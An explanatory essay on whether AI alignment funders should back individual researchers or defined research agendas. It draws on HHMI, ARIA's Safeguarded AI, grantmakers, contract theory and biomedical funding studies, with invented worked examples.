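# Whether alignment funders should back individual researchers or research agendas

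## What it means to fund a person or an agenda

AI alignment is the branch of AI safety research that tries to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend, and to keep them under human control as they grow more capable. Foundations, wealthy donors and governments fund some of this research through grants. They can fund a researcher and let her decide what to work on, or they can fund a *research agenda*, which is broader than one project but narrower than a field. An agenda consists of a stated problem, a proposed way to solve it and a list of next steps, and another researcher could take it over.

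The debate over whether to fund people or projects is older than alignment. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), an American philanthropy for biomedical science, has the motto "people, not projects", which HHMI's *Scientific Research* explains as generous, flexible support over long periods. Marketplace (2008), an American business news programme, reported that HHMI had committed more than $600 million to 56 scientists in one round and let them choose their topics. Tom Cech, then HHMI's president, argued that researchers often stumble on leads that differ from what they proposed, and that funding the person frees them to follow those leads. An interviewer for the Lasker Foundation later asked Robert Tjian, another former HHMI president, about the reverse policy of choosing a promising project first and then finding people to lead it. No study has yet compared the two policies within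 alignment.

### One grant, written two ways

In a hypothetical example, a funder grants $300,000, spread evenly over three years, to a researcher at a small nonprofit. She works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks. She wants to know whether a probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activity, can reveal that the model has a goal it hides from its users. *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025), an entry in Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's catalogue of the field, describes the agenda that includes such work. The agenda addresses concrete safety failures such as hidden goals. Its researchers use lightweight tools such as probes and learn from tests on proxy tasks, without first reverse-engineering the whole network.

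A funder makes a *person-based grant* to a researcher after reading her papers, talking to her colleagues and deciding she has good judgement. The award letter is short. It might commit the funder to paying for three years of her research on AI safety, and it lets her change the problem or the method without permission.

The letter for an *agenda-based grant* is longer because it has to describe the probing work. She will build a set of models with hidden goals planted in them by the end of year one, test probes on them in year two, and release the tools in year three. She is the *lead*, the person who sets the agenda's direction and decides which results matter. If she leaves, the nonprofit must propose a replacement.

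In the fifteenth month, with $125,000 spent, a government institute offers her a job and she takes it. Under the person-based letter, the funder keeps the remaining $175,000 because she was the reason for the grant, and the probing work stops unless a colleague wants to take it over. The funder need not count this as a loss, though. If it was betting on her, a better-staffed government institute may be part of what it hoped for. Under the agenda-based letter, the $175,000 stays with the probing work. The nonprofit has to find a successor, who then has to learn the work, and both take time from the remaining twenty-one months. If nobody suitable turns up, the replacement clause will have only delayed the end of the work.

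Suppose she stays but concludes that the approach has failed, because her probes respond to the wording she used when planting the goals and miss goals planted in other ways. With the person-based grant, she writes the funder a note and spends the $175,000 on something else. With the agenda-based grant, she has to ask, and the funder can approve a new plan, end the grant or look for a lead who still believes in probes. Someone else might make the method work, but if she is right that it has failed, hiring a new lead wastes the money. Because admitting failure puts her salary at risk, she may also say nothing and spend twenty-one months on work she no longer believes in.

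### Who makes such grants

The sum is realistic, since EA Funds' Transformative AI Fund typically pays $10,000 to $150,000 and rarely more than $300,000. It replaced the Long-Term Future Fund in August 2026, which had made small, early-stage grants since 2017, some to individuals with no institution behind them. EA Funds, the parent of both, pools donations from the effective altruism movement, whose members try to do the most good with the resources they have.

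Coefficient Giving works on a different scale. It was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025), and it has long worked closely with Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that the organization's commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding are on course to pass $1 billion in 2026.

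The last two funders in the group are British public bodies. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) runs the Alignment Project, a fund backed by other governments, charities and AI companies. According to AISI's *The Alignment Project*, the first round awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects. A project here is a piece of work with its own question and an end date, and an agenda might contain dozens of them. One example in AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* is a plan by Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford to test whether a particular training algorithm makes the outcome of AI training easier to predict.

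The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) borrows its model from ARPA, the American defence research agency. According to ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026), the agency hires Programme Directors, typically for three years with a possible two-year extension, and each director defines a programme and pays outside teams to carry it out. Its main alignment programme, Safeguarded AI, develops mathematical methods for proving that AI systems and their products are safe. David Dalrymple, known as davidad, led it for almost three years. In spring 2026 ARIA announced a *handover*, the passing of an agenda from its lead to a successor, and Nora Ammann took charge.

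### Three questions inside one slogan

"Fund people, not projects" runs together three decisions that a funder can make separately:

- what it judges when it selects a grantee
- what the grantee may spend the money on
- who keeps the money if the lead and the agenda part

If the hypothetical researcher takes the government job, the outcome depends on who keeps the money, and if she loses faith in probes, it depends on what she is allowed to spend the money on. Neither outcome depends on how the funder chose her.

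HHMI comes close to funding the person in every respect. It told a US House committee that it appoints scientists as investigators instead of awarding research grants, so the money isn't tied to a separate project. When it announced 27 new investigators, it said they were free to change direction if they needed to. Applicants still have to write about their research. UC Davis (2026) held a workshop for them, where panelists advised presenting a broad vision instead of the detailed aims that the National Institutes of Health expects, and writing as though the funding were already unrestricted. A funder can use a research plan to judge an applicant without requiring her to carry it out.

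ARIA is a mixed case. It hires the director first, and the director then decides what the programme should be, so selection is largely a judgement about a person. During the term the director can redirect the teams, but only within a programme that ARIA has agreed to pay for. When the term ends, the director leaves and the programme keeps the money, so ARIA's description of its programmes as "designed to outlive their founders" is fair as far as funding goes. The announcement came too soon after the handover to show whether the research itself survives a change of director.

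Large gifts to organisations can be mixed in a similar way. In 2026 Coefficient Giving approved $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, and it says it is ready to fund generously because it believes in particular teams. But a funder can choose an organisation because of its leader and still have the money stay with the organisation if the leader leaves.

The opposite mixture is also possible. A funder could choose the probing project over forty rivals based only on its plan, forbid spending on anything else, and add *portability*, a term that lets the money follow the researcher to a new employer. That grant would be agenda-based in selection and spending, but person-based when the researcher leaves.

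### What a successor can take over

A clause that keeps the money with the agenda when the lead leaves helps only as far as a successor can use the work left behind. That depends partly on the work's *legibility*, meaning how well an outsider can understand, judge and continue it from what its makers have written or built. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, which restated her programme's plan in May 2026, is a good example of a legible agenda. The plan responds to the problem that AI agents now write software far faster than anyone can check it. It proposes using AI for mathematical modelling and formal verification, which means proving that a system meets a precise specification. The next steps cover two technical areas, tools and applications. The tools area includes theory, infrastructure, human interaction with AI and governance, while applications start with cybersecurity. An outsider could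 understand and critique the plan from this document, but would also need the code, the proofs and the failed attempts to continue the work.

The rest is *tacit knowledge*, know-how that a researcher uses but has not put into words, and that people usually pass on by working together. The invented researcher may be able to tell at a glance that an odd probe result comes from a bug in the data, without being able to write down how she knows. For example, in grantmaking, the managers of the Long-Term Future Fund chose not to hand its name to a new team because, as *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* puts it, the fund's record is "mostly a reflection of particular people's judgement". The outgoing manager who wrote the announcement plans to advise the new fund, hoping to carry over some of what the old team learned.

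Ammann had helped shape Safeguarded AI from the start as its Science and Technology Lead before she took it over, so she could learn first-hand what davidad had never written down. Her succession shows that an insider can take over a programme of this kind, but it is little evidence of whether someone could do so from the documents alone.

### Why the choice is hard in alignment

Experienced leads are scarce. Coefficient Giving reports more promising projects than people to work on them. In *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, Berger and Oehlsen describe a severe shortage of both talent and institutions, and contrast the field with climate science, which has tens of thousands of researchers. Both accounts come from an organisation that is trying to attract people, and neither counts experienced leads separately from newcomers. However, AISI has acted on the same view. Its guidance to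 applicants sought expertise from researchers who may never have considered alignment before. The shortage hurts an agenda-based grant when the nonprofit looks for a replacement lead, and a person-based grant earlier, when the funder selects a researcher. An economist or mathematician new to alignment has a record only in another subject, so the funder has to guess how well her judgement will carry over.

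Researchers also disagree about method. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* (2025) lists 24 agendas that address the difficulty of specifying human values, and six that address the problem of building an AI that will accept correction or shutdown. The compilers call their list of problems noncanonical and trace it to one earlier list by davidad, so another specialist might well divide up the field differently. AISI lists many questions by discipline in *Our priority research areas*, but also invites proposals that fit none of them. Open Philanthropy gave grantees wide latitude in its early years, and Berger and Oehlsen say that it ended up funding people who disagreed about what the risks were as well as how to reduce them, which they regard as a strength. This disagreement leaves funders without a consensus to rely on when they choose an agenda or a person.

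People and agendas may also have been harder to tell apart in the past. The Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety says that, since its 2024 edition, its agendas have become "less charisma-based and more about solution type". The remark appears in a list of changes to the review's categories, so it may reflect how the compilers sort agendas more than how the field has changed.

Feedback on alignment research is slow and sometimes never comes, because researchers often want a method to work on systems that nobody has built yet. AISI warns that methods which work on today's models may fail on later ones, so success now is weak evidence of success later. A failure on today's models may also mislead. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), davidad gave much faster feedback as one reason Safeguarded AI was turning towards computer security. The invented funder can't get feedback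 that quickly. When its lead reports that probing has failed, her report may be most of the evidence it will ever get. Whether the funder believes the report then depends on its judgement of her, even if the grant was for the agenda.

AI progress can also make a plan outdated before the money is spent, as it did at Safeguarded AI. ARIA's original plan, published in early 2024, included £18 million for a nonprofit to develop the machine-learning capabilities the programme would need. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* describes a first phase that paid up to five teams to spend three and a half months preparing full proposals. By November 2025, ARIA had cancelled the selection. Every frontier model of the previous year had done better than davidad expected, and he now thought many of the missing capabilities would soon arrive without ARIA's help. ARIA redirected the £18 million to the programme's mathematical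 tools, which davidad expected to become more valuable as the models improved.

A three-year grant signed when that plan came out would still have had more than a year to run. A person-based grant for the machine-learning work would have let the researcher move to the tools without the funder's consent. An agenda-based grant would have required that consent, and a funder slower than ARIA might have kept paying for capabilities that others were about to supply.

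## The theoretical case for each kind of grant

A researcher who needs permission to drop a failing method has a reason to avoid risky methods. The same problem arises in companies, where shareholders may want a manager to try something new but the manager would rather keep his job. In *Motivating Innovation* (2011), the economist Gustavo Manso worked out what contract would solve it. His answer gives funders a reason to keep paying someone whose first attempt has failed, but it depends on conditions that alignment research mostly doesn't meet.

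### A model in which failure earns money

The model has two periods, and each ends in success or failure. In each period the worker can use a known method, try a new one, or shirk. The interpretability researcher from the earlier example could build another behavioural test like those she has built before or try her probes for hidden goals. At first the new method is less likely to work than the known one, but after a single success it would be the more likely of the two to work.

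In Manso's numerical example, the known method succeeds half the time. The new method has a 30% chance of success at first, which rises to 70% after a success and drops to about 13% after a failure. Someone who shirks still succeeds a quarter of the time by luck.

Exploring, in this model, means trying the new method first, keeping it if it works and going back to the known one if it fails. Call the known method's chance of success *p*, the new method's starting chance *q*, and its chance after one success *r*. Using the known method twice gives 2*p* expected successes. Exploring gives

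*q* + *qr* + (1 − *q*)*p*

which is larger than 2*p* when *q* is above *p* / (1 + *r* − *p*). With the example's numbers that threshold is about 42%, and the new method starts at only 30%. Exploring yields 0.86 expected successes and playing safe yields 1, so a funder that cared only about these two periods shouldn't want her to explore.

Exploring is the better choice over a longer horizon. If the researcher tries the new method once and then sticks with whichever method looks better, exploring pulls ahead in the fifth period, by 2.54 successes to 2.50. Manso makes the same point in general terms and adds that a team should take more such risks than an individual, because everyone on the team can use what one member learns. A charity that wants the whole field to benefit is in much the same position.

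The value of exploring also depends on the researcher being free to drop an approach that fails. If her grant required her to keep working on probes after they had failed, her expected successes over two periods would fall from 0.86 to 0.60.

The funder sees the researcher's results but not which method she used, so it can only base her pay on the sequence of successes and failures. Her pay also can't be negative. The table shows the least the funder can pay her to take each course of action, calculated from Manso's formulas and example numbers, assuming effort costs her 1 per period under either method.

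| First period, then second | Pay that makes her use the known method | Pay that makes her explore |
|---|---|---|
| Success, success | 8 | 13.3 |
| Failure, success | 4 | 4.7 |
| Success, failure | 4 | 0 |
| Failure, failure | 0 | 0.7 |

The middle column is ordinary pay for performance, at 4 per success. The right-hand column pays more to someone who fails twice than to someone who succeeds and then fails, because an early failure is evidence that she explored. It happens 70% of the time if she tries the new method and 50% if she plays safe. Two successes in a row are slightly more likely if she plays safe, at 25% against 21%. The funder can't pay for failure alone, because a shirker fails most often. It adds the large prize for two successes because a worker who shirks at the start has at most a 12.5% chance of winning it. When the new method is more likely to succeed, the payment for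 failing disappears and the funder relies on late rewards.

The funder also has to commit to both periods at the start, because with these numbers no series of one-period contracts can make her explore. Paying for success in the first period pushes her towards the known method, and paying for failure encourages her to shirk. She also needs to find out whether her first attempt failed, or she won't know to switch. The threat of dismissal discourages shirking but also makes the known method more attractive, so it can help or hinder exploration.

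Ederer and Manso tested these ideas in a laboratory, where subjects ran a simulated lemonade stand for 20 periods. Subjects could fine-tune the previous manager's choices or move to a new location and change the product radically. *Incentives for Innovation* (Manso 2008) reports that 80% of subjects finished in the best location when they were paid half the profits of the last ten periods, compared with 60% on a fixed wage and 40% with ordinary profit sharing. The fixed-wage group explored a lot, but only 55% of them kept careful track of their choices and profits, compared with 82% of those paid for late profits. When a threat to end the game after poor early profits was added to the late-profit scheme, the share finishing in the best location fell from 80% to 45%. Adding a severance payment raised it to about 65%.

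A three-year person-based grant tolerates failure, as this contract requires, but it pays the same whatever happens, which makes it closer to the fixed wage. The prospect of a bigger grant next time would have to serve as the late reward. An agenda-based funder could offer the same tolerance by promising to keep paying after a failed first year and to let the lead then change her method. So the model is an argument against yearly renewal based on results, and against plans that a researcher can't abandon. It has little bearing on whether a funder should select people or plans, because it assumes the worker is already in place.

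### Where alignment differs from the model

The contract depends on a late success that both sides can see. An alignment funder may never see one, since probes that work on today's models may still fail on later ones. Without a visible late success, the funder can't make the two largest payments in the right-hand column. That leaves only the small payment for an early failure, which a shirker would collect more often than a researcher who does the work.

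Manso discusses a similar case, in which nobody can verify junior employees' long-term performance, and suggests that a company can rely on a reputation for tolerating failure. He also considers an employer who can roughly observe which method a worker is using. That employer should base part of the worker's pay on the choice of method, and a larger part the more clearly the employer can observe it. This second idea seems more useful in alignment. A funder that can't tell whether probes will work on future models can still check whether the researcher looked for ways they might fail and published what she found. It can do that only if she writes down what she did and it employs somebody able to judge her work, so the lack of visible success is a reason to favor legible work.

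Alignment has no known method with an established success rate. Manso says the choice can just as well be between more and less innovative strategies, which makes his argument easier to apply to alignment, but the funder and the researcher may then disagree about what counts as success. A low-risk paper can help a researcher's career without advancing the funder's goals.

The worker in the model also dislikes effort and has to be paid to make it. If she didn't mind effort, her interests wouldn't conflict with the funder's, and the funder could let her choose the method. Many alignment researchers took up the subject because they worry about AI, so they may be closer to this case than a manager with stock options is. If so, the funder would only need to let them stop when something fails, rather than reward failure, to get them to take risks.

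Manso leaves the question of a researcher's ability to later research. Halac and colleagues (2016), in *Optimal Contracts for Experimentation*, studied an employer who can see neither the worker's effort nor her ability. The most profitable contract typically makes a less able worker stop experimenting too early, which wouldn't happen if the employer could see either one. A funder that offers economists and mathematicians new to alignment the same freedom as a proven lead is therefore using terms designed for people whose ability it already knows.

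### The argument for choosing people

Several writers on science funding want funders to judge researchers because they think judging proposals wastes time. Bollen, Carpenter and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Resource Allocation in Science*, cite an estimate that European researchers spent time worth €1.4 billion on failed applications to Horizon 2020, a European Union research programme that handed out €5.5 billion. At one Canadian council, preparing an application costs about C$40,000, which is more than the C$30,000 needed to give a qualified researcher a basic grant without an application. They also cite an analysis of 102,740 National Institutes of Health grants that found almost no relationship between reviewers' scores and later output. But all of those proposals had won funding, so the analysis suggests that reviewers can't rank good proposals finely, not that they can't tell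 good ones from bad. Scheffer and Bollen suggest that drawing proposals at random might do as well, and a funder persuaded by the evidence on scores could as reasonably run a lottery as fund people.

The positive argument for funding individual researchers is that a whole career gives the funder more evidence than one proposal. Bollen and colleagues support it with a study of Howard Hughes investigators. They would go further and replace the funding committee with a system in which every scientist receives the same basic sum and passes on a fixed share, say half, of everything she receives to other scientists. Someone who received $50,000 from the government and $150,000 from her peers would give away $100,000 and keep the rest.

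The earlier *Collective allocation of science funding* (Bollen, Crandall and colleagues, 2013) simulated this scheme with 867,872 scientists, assuming that each would fund the people she cites. It matched 65,610 of them to real American funding records and found a correlation of 0.27 between simulated and actual funding. The overall spread of money was similar in both, and the paper describes them as highly similar, but a correlation of 0.27 accounts for only about 7% of the variation between individuals, so the scheme would give many scientists very different sums from the ones they receive now.

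An argument by the physicists Navascués and Budroni (2018) applies more directly to the mathematical side of alignment. In *Theoretical research without projects*, they point out that a theorist who could explain how she was going to prove a theorem would already have proved it. Her proposal is therefore partly fiction, and following it faithfully would make her a worse scientist. They would fund theorists based on their recent output, but they leave open how to measure it. An alignment funder would have to decide that first, and counting papers seems a poor measure when researchers disagree about which problems matter.

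Private donors have further reasons to back individuals. A donor who has known a researcher for years may have better information about her than any committee does, and the grant doesn't have to pay for offices and accountants. A nonprofit's survival is also weak evidence that it does good work, because one whose results nobody can measure may last a long time without producing anything useful, while a company that did the same would eventually go bankrupt. Backing many people who think differently spreads the risk, since colleagues in one organisation tend to make similar mistakes. Tyler Cowen, the economist who runs the grant programme Emergent Ventures, gives to individuals partly because he expects them to understand what is important better than he does. However, some of an organisation's overhead is useful because it helps the organisation replace an employee who leaves, whereas an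 independent researcher has no one to take over.

The case for funding people assumes that the funder can recognise good researchers, but it may only recognise the ones it knows. *Fund people not projects?* (2011), a reply to an article in which the medical researcher John Ioannidis had called for funding people, objected that prominent scientists already get sketchy ideas funded while obscure ones have to argue much harder. *Should we fund projects or people?* (2011) added that making famous scientists keep writing proposals at least means somebody vets their ideas, and asked where new people would come from if funders backed only an elite. Navascués and Budroni want to fund people but share this worry. They show that if a funder favours past grantees over others with equal results, the total output of science can fall to a tiny fraction of what it could be.

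Bollen and colleagues propose rules to prevent the worst favouritism, such as barring scientists from giving money to their advisers, students, close collaborators or colleagues at the same institution. In alignment, a rule that strict would probably exclude many of the people who know an applicant's work best. The field also depends heavily on one funder. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*, a guide from a careers nonprofit, reports that Coefficient Giving alone gave over $400 million in 2025. An alignment researcher whom Coefficient Giving's staff don't know or don't think highly of has no other funder of that size to go to, whereas a biologist overlooked by one agency can try several others.

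Accountability is the other weak point. If a researcher promised only to do good work and has little to show for it after three years, the funder can't easily tell bad luck from bad judgement. It can review her record before giving her more money, but it then faces the problem of invisible success again, with no plan to compare her results against.

### The argument for choosing plans

Sophie Kim (2026), in *What's wrong with grantmaking?*, argues that funders should choose the plan first and then the person. An ordinary application combines three jobs: working out what the field needs, designing a project, and finding someone to run it. The applicant has to be good at all three, though someone who sees what the field needs may be very bad at running a project, and the funder has to judge all three at once. Kim would have specialists do the first two jobs. The funder would publish detailed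 plans, invite people to apply to carry them out, and then only have to judge whether each applicant can carry out the chosen plan.

She also criticises the informal way funders do this now. Grantmakers with an idea look through their own contacts for someone to lead it, which works only if they know the right person. Sometimes they persuade a candidate to apply, then decide he isn't suitable and have to turn him down. A public call would reach people they have never met, which partly answers the complaint about favouritism.

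Kim gives two examples. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, runs an open call, the Launch Sequence, which pays $10,000 for each proposal it publishes and $1,000 for an idea. Authors don't have to lead the work themselves, and the institute helps find someone who will. Atlas Computing, a nonprofit, wants to employ people full-time to find problems that no existing organisation covers and prepare those problems for others to solve. Kim reports no results from either, so the examples show that funders can organise grants this way, but not that doing so produces better research.

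An agenda-based grant is attractive because the plan isn't tied to the lead researcher. If she leaves, a successor could start from the same document. But the document predates the work, so it wouldn't include anything the first lead learned by doing it.

The plan also has to be good, and Kim says that people who can think critically about what the field needs are hard to find and rarely willing to leave their jobs. Splitting up the work lets those people contribute part-time, but it doesn't create more of them. Events can make even able planners' plans outdated, as happened at Safeguarded AI. A strategist who never has to choose between applicants or watch a project struggle may also be slow to discover that her plans don't work.

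An applicant may also take on a plan without understanding it. People often work better on their own ideas, and even a long document leaves out some of its author's reasons, partly because some are hard to put into words. Suppose someone else had written the probing plan, and the researcher had been hired to lead it because they were good at machine learning. If the probes turned out to respond to the wording used to plant the goals, the plan's author would see at once that this threatened the whole approach. The hired lead might treat it as a bug, fix the wording and deliver the tools on time.

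Charity incubators match founders with ideas that someone else chose, but a founder who copies a health programme that has worked elsewhere has less to discover than a researcher testing an unproven method. Kim's approach therefore looks most promising for work whose result an outsider can check, such as a dataset, a software tool or a repeat of an earlier experiment. It looks weaker where the main task is to find out whether the plan makes sense.

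### A worked example with invented numbers

The choice between the two kinds of grant depends on what goes wrong, as an example with invented figures shows. A lead researcher on a three-year grant produces 100 units of useful research a year. After the first year, there is a 20% chance that she leaves, a 30% chance that she finds her research direction has failed, and a 50% chance that she carries on.

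Under a person-based grant, the first year yields 100. There is a 50% chance that the researcher carries on for the next two years, which adds 0.5 × 200, or 100. There is a 30% chance that her direction fails and she moves to new work worth 60 a year, which adds 0.3 × 120, or 36. If she leaves, the remaining years yield nothing. The expected total is 236.

Under an agenda-based grant she also has to document her work, which reduces her output by 10 units a year, so she produces 90 in the first year. If she carries on, that adds 0.5 × 180, or 90. If she leaves, a successor produces a net 50 a year, which adds 0.2 × 100, or 20. If the direction fails, the grant produces nothing more, because it pays only for that direction. The expected total is 200.

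The order reverses if departures rise to 40% and failures fall to 10%. The person-based grant now yields 212 and the agenda-based grant 220.

A third option is a *mixed grant*, which lets the lead researcher change direction, requires her to document her work, and pays for a successor if she leaves.

| Grant | 20% leave, 30% fail | 40% leave, 10% fail |
|---|---|---|
| Person-based | 236 | 212 |
| Agenda-based | 200 | 220 |
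| Mixed | 230 | 230 |

The mixed grant produces the same total whether a successor takes over or the lead changes direction, because of how the numbers were chosen. A successor produces 50 a year, and a lead who has changed direction would produce 60 but loses 10 to documentation.

The person-based grant does better than the mixed one when few leads leave, because most of the notes the mixed grant pays for will never be read by a successor. With these figures, the mixed grant does better once more than 25% of leads leave. It never does worse than the agenda-based grant, and does better whenever there is some chance of failure. A funder that thought the two columns equally likely would expect 224 from the person-based grant, 210 from the agenda-based one and 230 from the mixed one.

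The comparison depends heavily on the successor's output. If she produces 25 a year instead of 50, the mixed grant yields 220 and 210, and the person-based grant yields more in both columns.

The example also leaves out the value of returned money. When a lead leaves under a person-based grant, the funder keeps two years of funding, which the table values at zero. If the funder can spend it on other research worth 50 a year, the person-based totals rise to 256 and 252. The agenda-based totals rise to 230 in both columns if the funder ends the grant when the direction fails. The mixed grant never returns any money, so it stays at 230 and is now worth less than the person-based grant in both columns. Paying for a successor makes sense only if she would do more with the money than the funder's next-best applicant, which is more likely when good applicants are scarce.

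Every lead in the example is equally good, so the example can't show whether funders find better leads by judging people or by judging plans. It also uses averages, but a few large successes may account for most of the value of research, and a funder hoping for those might accept a lower average. The example also leaves out the value of the lead's work in her new job, but she would do the same work there under any of the three grants, so counting it would add the same amount to each. That would change if the grant's terms affected her decision to leave, for instance because a portable grant let her take the money with her.

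Finally, the example assumes that the lead is right when she thinks her direction has failed, and that she tells the funder. If she is wrong and is free to change course, the funder loses whatever a more patient successor would have produced. If she keeps quiet to protect her salary, the agenda-based grant yields nothing for two years and the funder doesn't get its money back.

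## Evidence from biomedical science on free funding and the loss of leading scientists

The worked example used invented figures for how much a researcher gains from being free to change course and how much research suffers when it loses its leader, because nobody has measured either in alignment. Economists have studied both in American biomedical research, a field with thousands of laboratories, where databases record almost every grant, paper and citation.

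### Howard Hughes investigators and NIH grantees

Most academic life scientists in the United States depend on grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). The standard NIH grant, the R01, pays for a particular project with stated aims, and reviewers usually want preliminary results before they approve it. HHMI investigators are not tied to a particular project. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso compared careers under the two systems in *Incentives and Creativity* (2009; final journal version 2011).

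The economists chose HHMI because its terms resemble the contract in Manso's model. Most appointments in their sample ran for five years, and investigators who lost theirs received two more years of funding while they looked for other support. For each review, investigators submitted only five papers and a short plan. To check that HHMI tolerated early failure, the economists looked at who kept their appointments. HHMI dropped about 15% of investigators after the first term and 28% of the remainder after the second, and a thin publication record made dismissal more likely only at the second review.

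The economists compared 73 investigators appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 winners of early-career prizes from charities such as Pew and Searle. They chose prize winners over ordinary biologists because HHMI picks people who are already outstanding. Senior scientists award these prizes for promise, much as HHMI does, but the prizes are small and run out, so the winners still needed NIH grants. Even so, before HHMI chose them, the investigators had published an average of 8.5 papers among the most-cited 1% in the life sciences for their year, against 3.7 for the prize winners.

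The economists made two adjustments for that head start. First, they estimated each scientist's chance of being appointed an HHMI investigator from her publications, NIH funding, career age, gender and type of laboratory. They then weighted the prize winners so that a winner with a 50% chance counted nine times as much as one with a 10% chance, which made the comparison group more like the investigators. They dropped four investigators whose records no prize winner could match and 45 prize winners who had almost no chance of appointment.

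Second, they compared changes over time (difference-in-differences). Suppose an investigator went from two highly cited papers a year to four, while similar prize winners went from two to three. The estimated effect of the appointment would be one extra highly cited paper a year. This method removes any fixed difference in talent, but it assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without HHMI.

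The table converts the paper's estimates into percentages. Each figure is the extra output associated with an HHMI appointment.

| Papers counted | Simple comparison | Change over time | Change over time, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| All papers | 52% | 19% | 39% |
| Most-cited 5% | 108% | 34% | 55% |
| Most-cited 1% | 162% | 44% | 97% |

Azoulay and colleagues prefer the right-hand column, and advocates of funding individual researchers usually quote its last figure. That figure is very imprecise because there are so few investigators. Its standard error implies a 95% range of roughly 23% to 215%.

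For three years after appointment, the two groups produced highly cited papers at about the same rate. The investigators pulled ahead only after four or five years. Some of the investigators the economists interviewed had waited until their first renewal to branch out.

The economists also estimated that the investigators published 35% more flops, meaning papers that ranked lower in citations than anything the scientist had published before appointment. They regard this as evidence of riskier research, because a funder that merely picked stars shouldn't see more flops. But the investigators also published more papers overall. In the weighted comparisons without the adjustment for change over time, flops rose by 31% or 37%, depending on the weights, and all papers rose by about 26%. Given the margins of error, those figures are too close to show that a larger share of the investigators' papers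 flopped.

The evidence on change of topic is clearer, but the difference is small. Each paper in the database has subject keywords from a National Library of Medicine list. Among the investigators, 8.5% of the keywords on later papers had also appeared on their papers from before appointment, compared with 10.4% among the prize winners. After adjustment, the economists estimated that the investigators' overlap was about 10% lower than the prize winners'. Roughly nine in ten keywords were new in both groups, so by this measure the scientists on project grants changed topic almost as much as those whom HHMI had told to follow their curiosity. The keywords are detailed, though, so a new one needn't mean a new problem.

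One reason may be that NIH grants restrict researchers less in practice than their terms suggest. In 1980 the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked NIH to fund three projects. Reviewers liked two of them and told him to drop the third, a way of altering chosen genes in mammalian cells. He put almost all his effort into the third, though he expected to lose his funding if he failed. NIH renewed the grant in 1984, and in 2007 he shared a Nobel prize for the work. Researchers can gain some freedom more safely by applying for grants for work that is nearly done. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2012), in *NIH Peer Review*, report that applicants have often completed two of a proposal's three aims before they apply, and use the new money to prepare the next proposal.

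### What else could explain the gap

HHMI may have picked people who were about to do their best work anyway. Its panel studied the nominees' plans and credentials in depth, whereas the economists could weight only for what the databases record. Their model accounts for about 16% of the variation in who got an appointment. The science blog Nintil, in a detailed review of the study, compares the problem to choosing fund managers. Among the hundred managers with the best recent returns, some are skilled and others have been lucky, and the lucky ones will soon fall back. Someone who could pick out the skilled ones would seem to have improved their performance, even if she had only selected them. Nintil notes that the prize winners' output of highly cited papers does fall after the date of appointment, as this explanation would predict.

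Azoulay and colleagues concede that they can't rule this out, but reply that the two groups' earlier work was about equally novel. They also argue that HHMI's judges are unlikely to be much better at spotting explorers, because the same sort of senior scientists sit on the prize panels. They add that universities nominated the candidates, so adventurous scientists couldn't simply put themselves forward. Nintil answers that universities would have known what HHMI liked.

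The 97% effect on the most-cited papers is also suspiciously large. Nintil puts more trust in the unweighted change over time, which is 44%. But the economists have a reason to distrust that figure, because the investigators were unusually productive just before HHMI appointed them, which makes their later gains look smaller. The true effect could be anywhere between the two figures, or below both if the panel was good at predicting which scientists would succeed.

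HHMI investigators had more money as well as more freedom. Azoulay and colleagues acknowledge that the investigators published no more papers per dollar than NIH grantees. The prestige of an appointment may also have attracted citations, though Azoulay and colleagues cite separate work that found it had only a modest effect on citations to a scientist's older papers.

Even if HHMI caused the whole difference, the study can't show that choosing people over projects was responsible. Investigators also got longer terms, a lenient first review, a cushion if they lost their appointment, and detailed criticism from leading scientists, all of which an agenda-based funder could offer. Azoulay and colleagues doubt that HHMI could expand the scheme much, because the results may not hold for less exceptional scientists and the reviewers' feedback might get worse if they had to give it to many more people.

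NIH's Pioneer Award similarly pays scientists about $700,000 a year for five years to pursue bold ideas. Nintil describes an evaluation of the 35 winners from 2004 to 2006, in which 94 experts judged 1,923 papers by the winners and several comparison groups. The experts rated the Pioneers' work above that of similar R01 holders, and HHMI investigators' work slightly higher still. But the same money spent on randomly chosen R01 grants would have produced about twice as many papers and, in most cases, more total citations. A funder that wants a few exceptional results might still prefer the Pioneers, although the evaluation didn't compare exceptional papers per dollar.

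Interviews from an earlier evaluation bear more directly on the choice that alignment funders face. Seven of 21 Pioneers had changed the research they planned, and six thought their project had failed. Among applicants who did not win the award, 80% pursued their idea at least in part, with other grants or no grant, and 24% pursued it completely. If scientists can fund most of their ideas elsewhere, a comparison between winners and losers reflects the effect of other funders as much as that of the award.

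Azoulay and colleagues wanted to settle such questions with randomised trials. NIH could apply new rules to some review panels, leave the others unchanged and follow the applicants for years. They answered the objection that this would put scientists' careers at risk by saying that every funding system already puts them at risk.

### What researchers say they would do with more time or money

A survey can vary one grant term at a time, but only for hypothetical grants. In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) asked 4,175 American professors to imagine receiving a grant, whose value they randomly varied from $100,000 to $2 million and whose length they randomly varied from two to ten years. From a list of five changes the grant would let them make, the professors then picked the two most important. Across all versions of the grant, 61% chose enlarging their current projects,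 53% taking on riskier projects, 36% working faster, 33% pursuing new directions and 17% getting more accurate results.

Changing the terms made little difference. Doubling the length of the grant cut the share who chose speed by about four percentage points and had no detectable effect, on average, on willingness to take risks. Tenured professors' willingness to take risks responded by about seven points more than that of untenured ones. Myers explained to Nature that a professor who must win a new contract every year or two cares more about the next year's results than about whether a grant lasts five years or ten.

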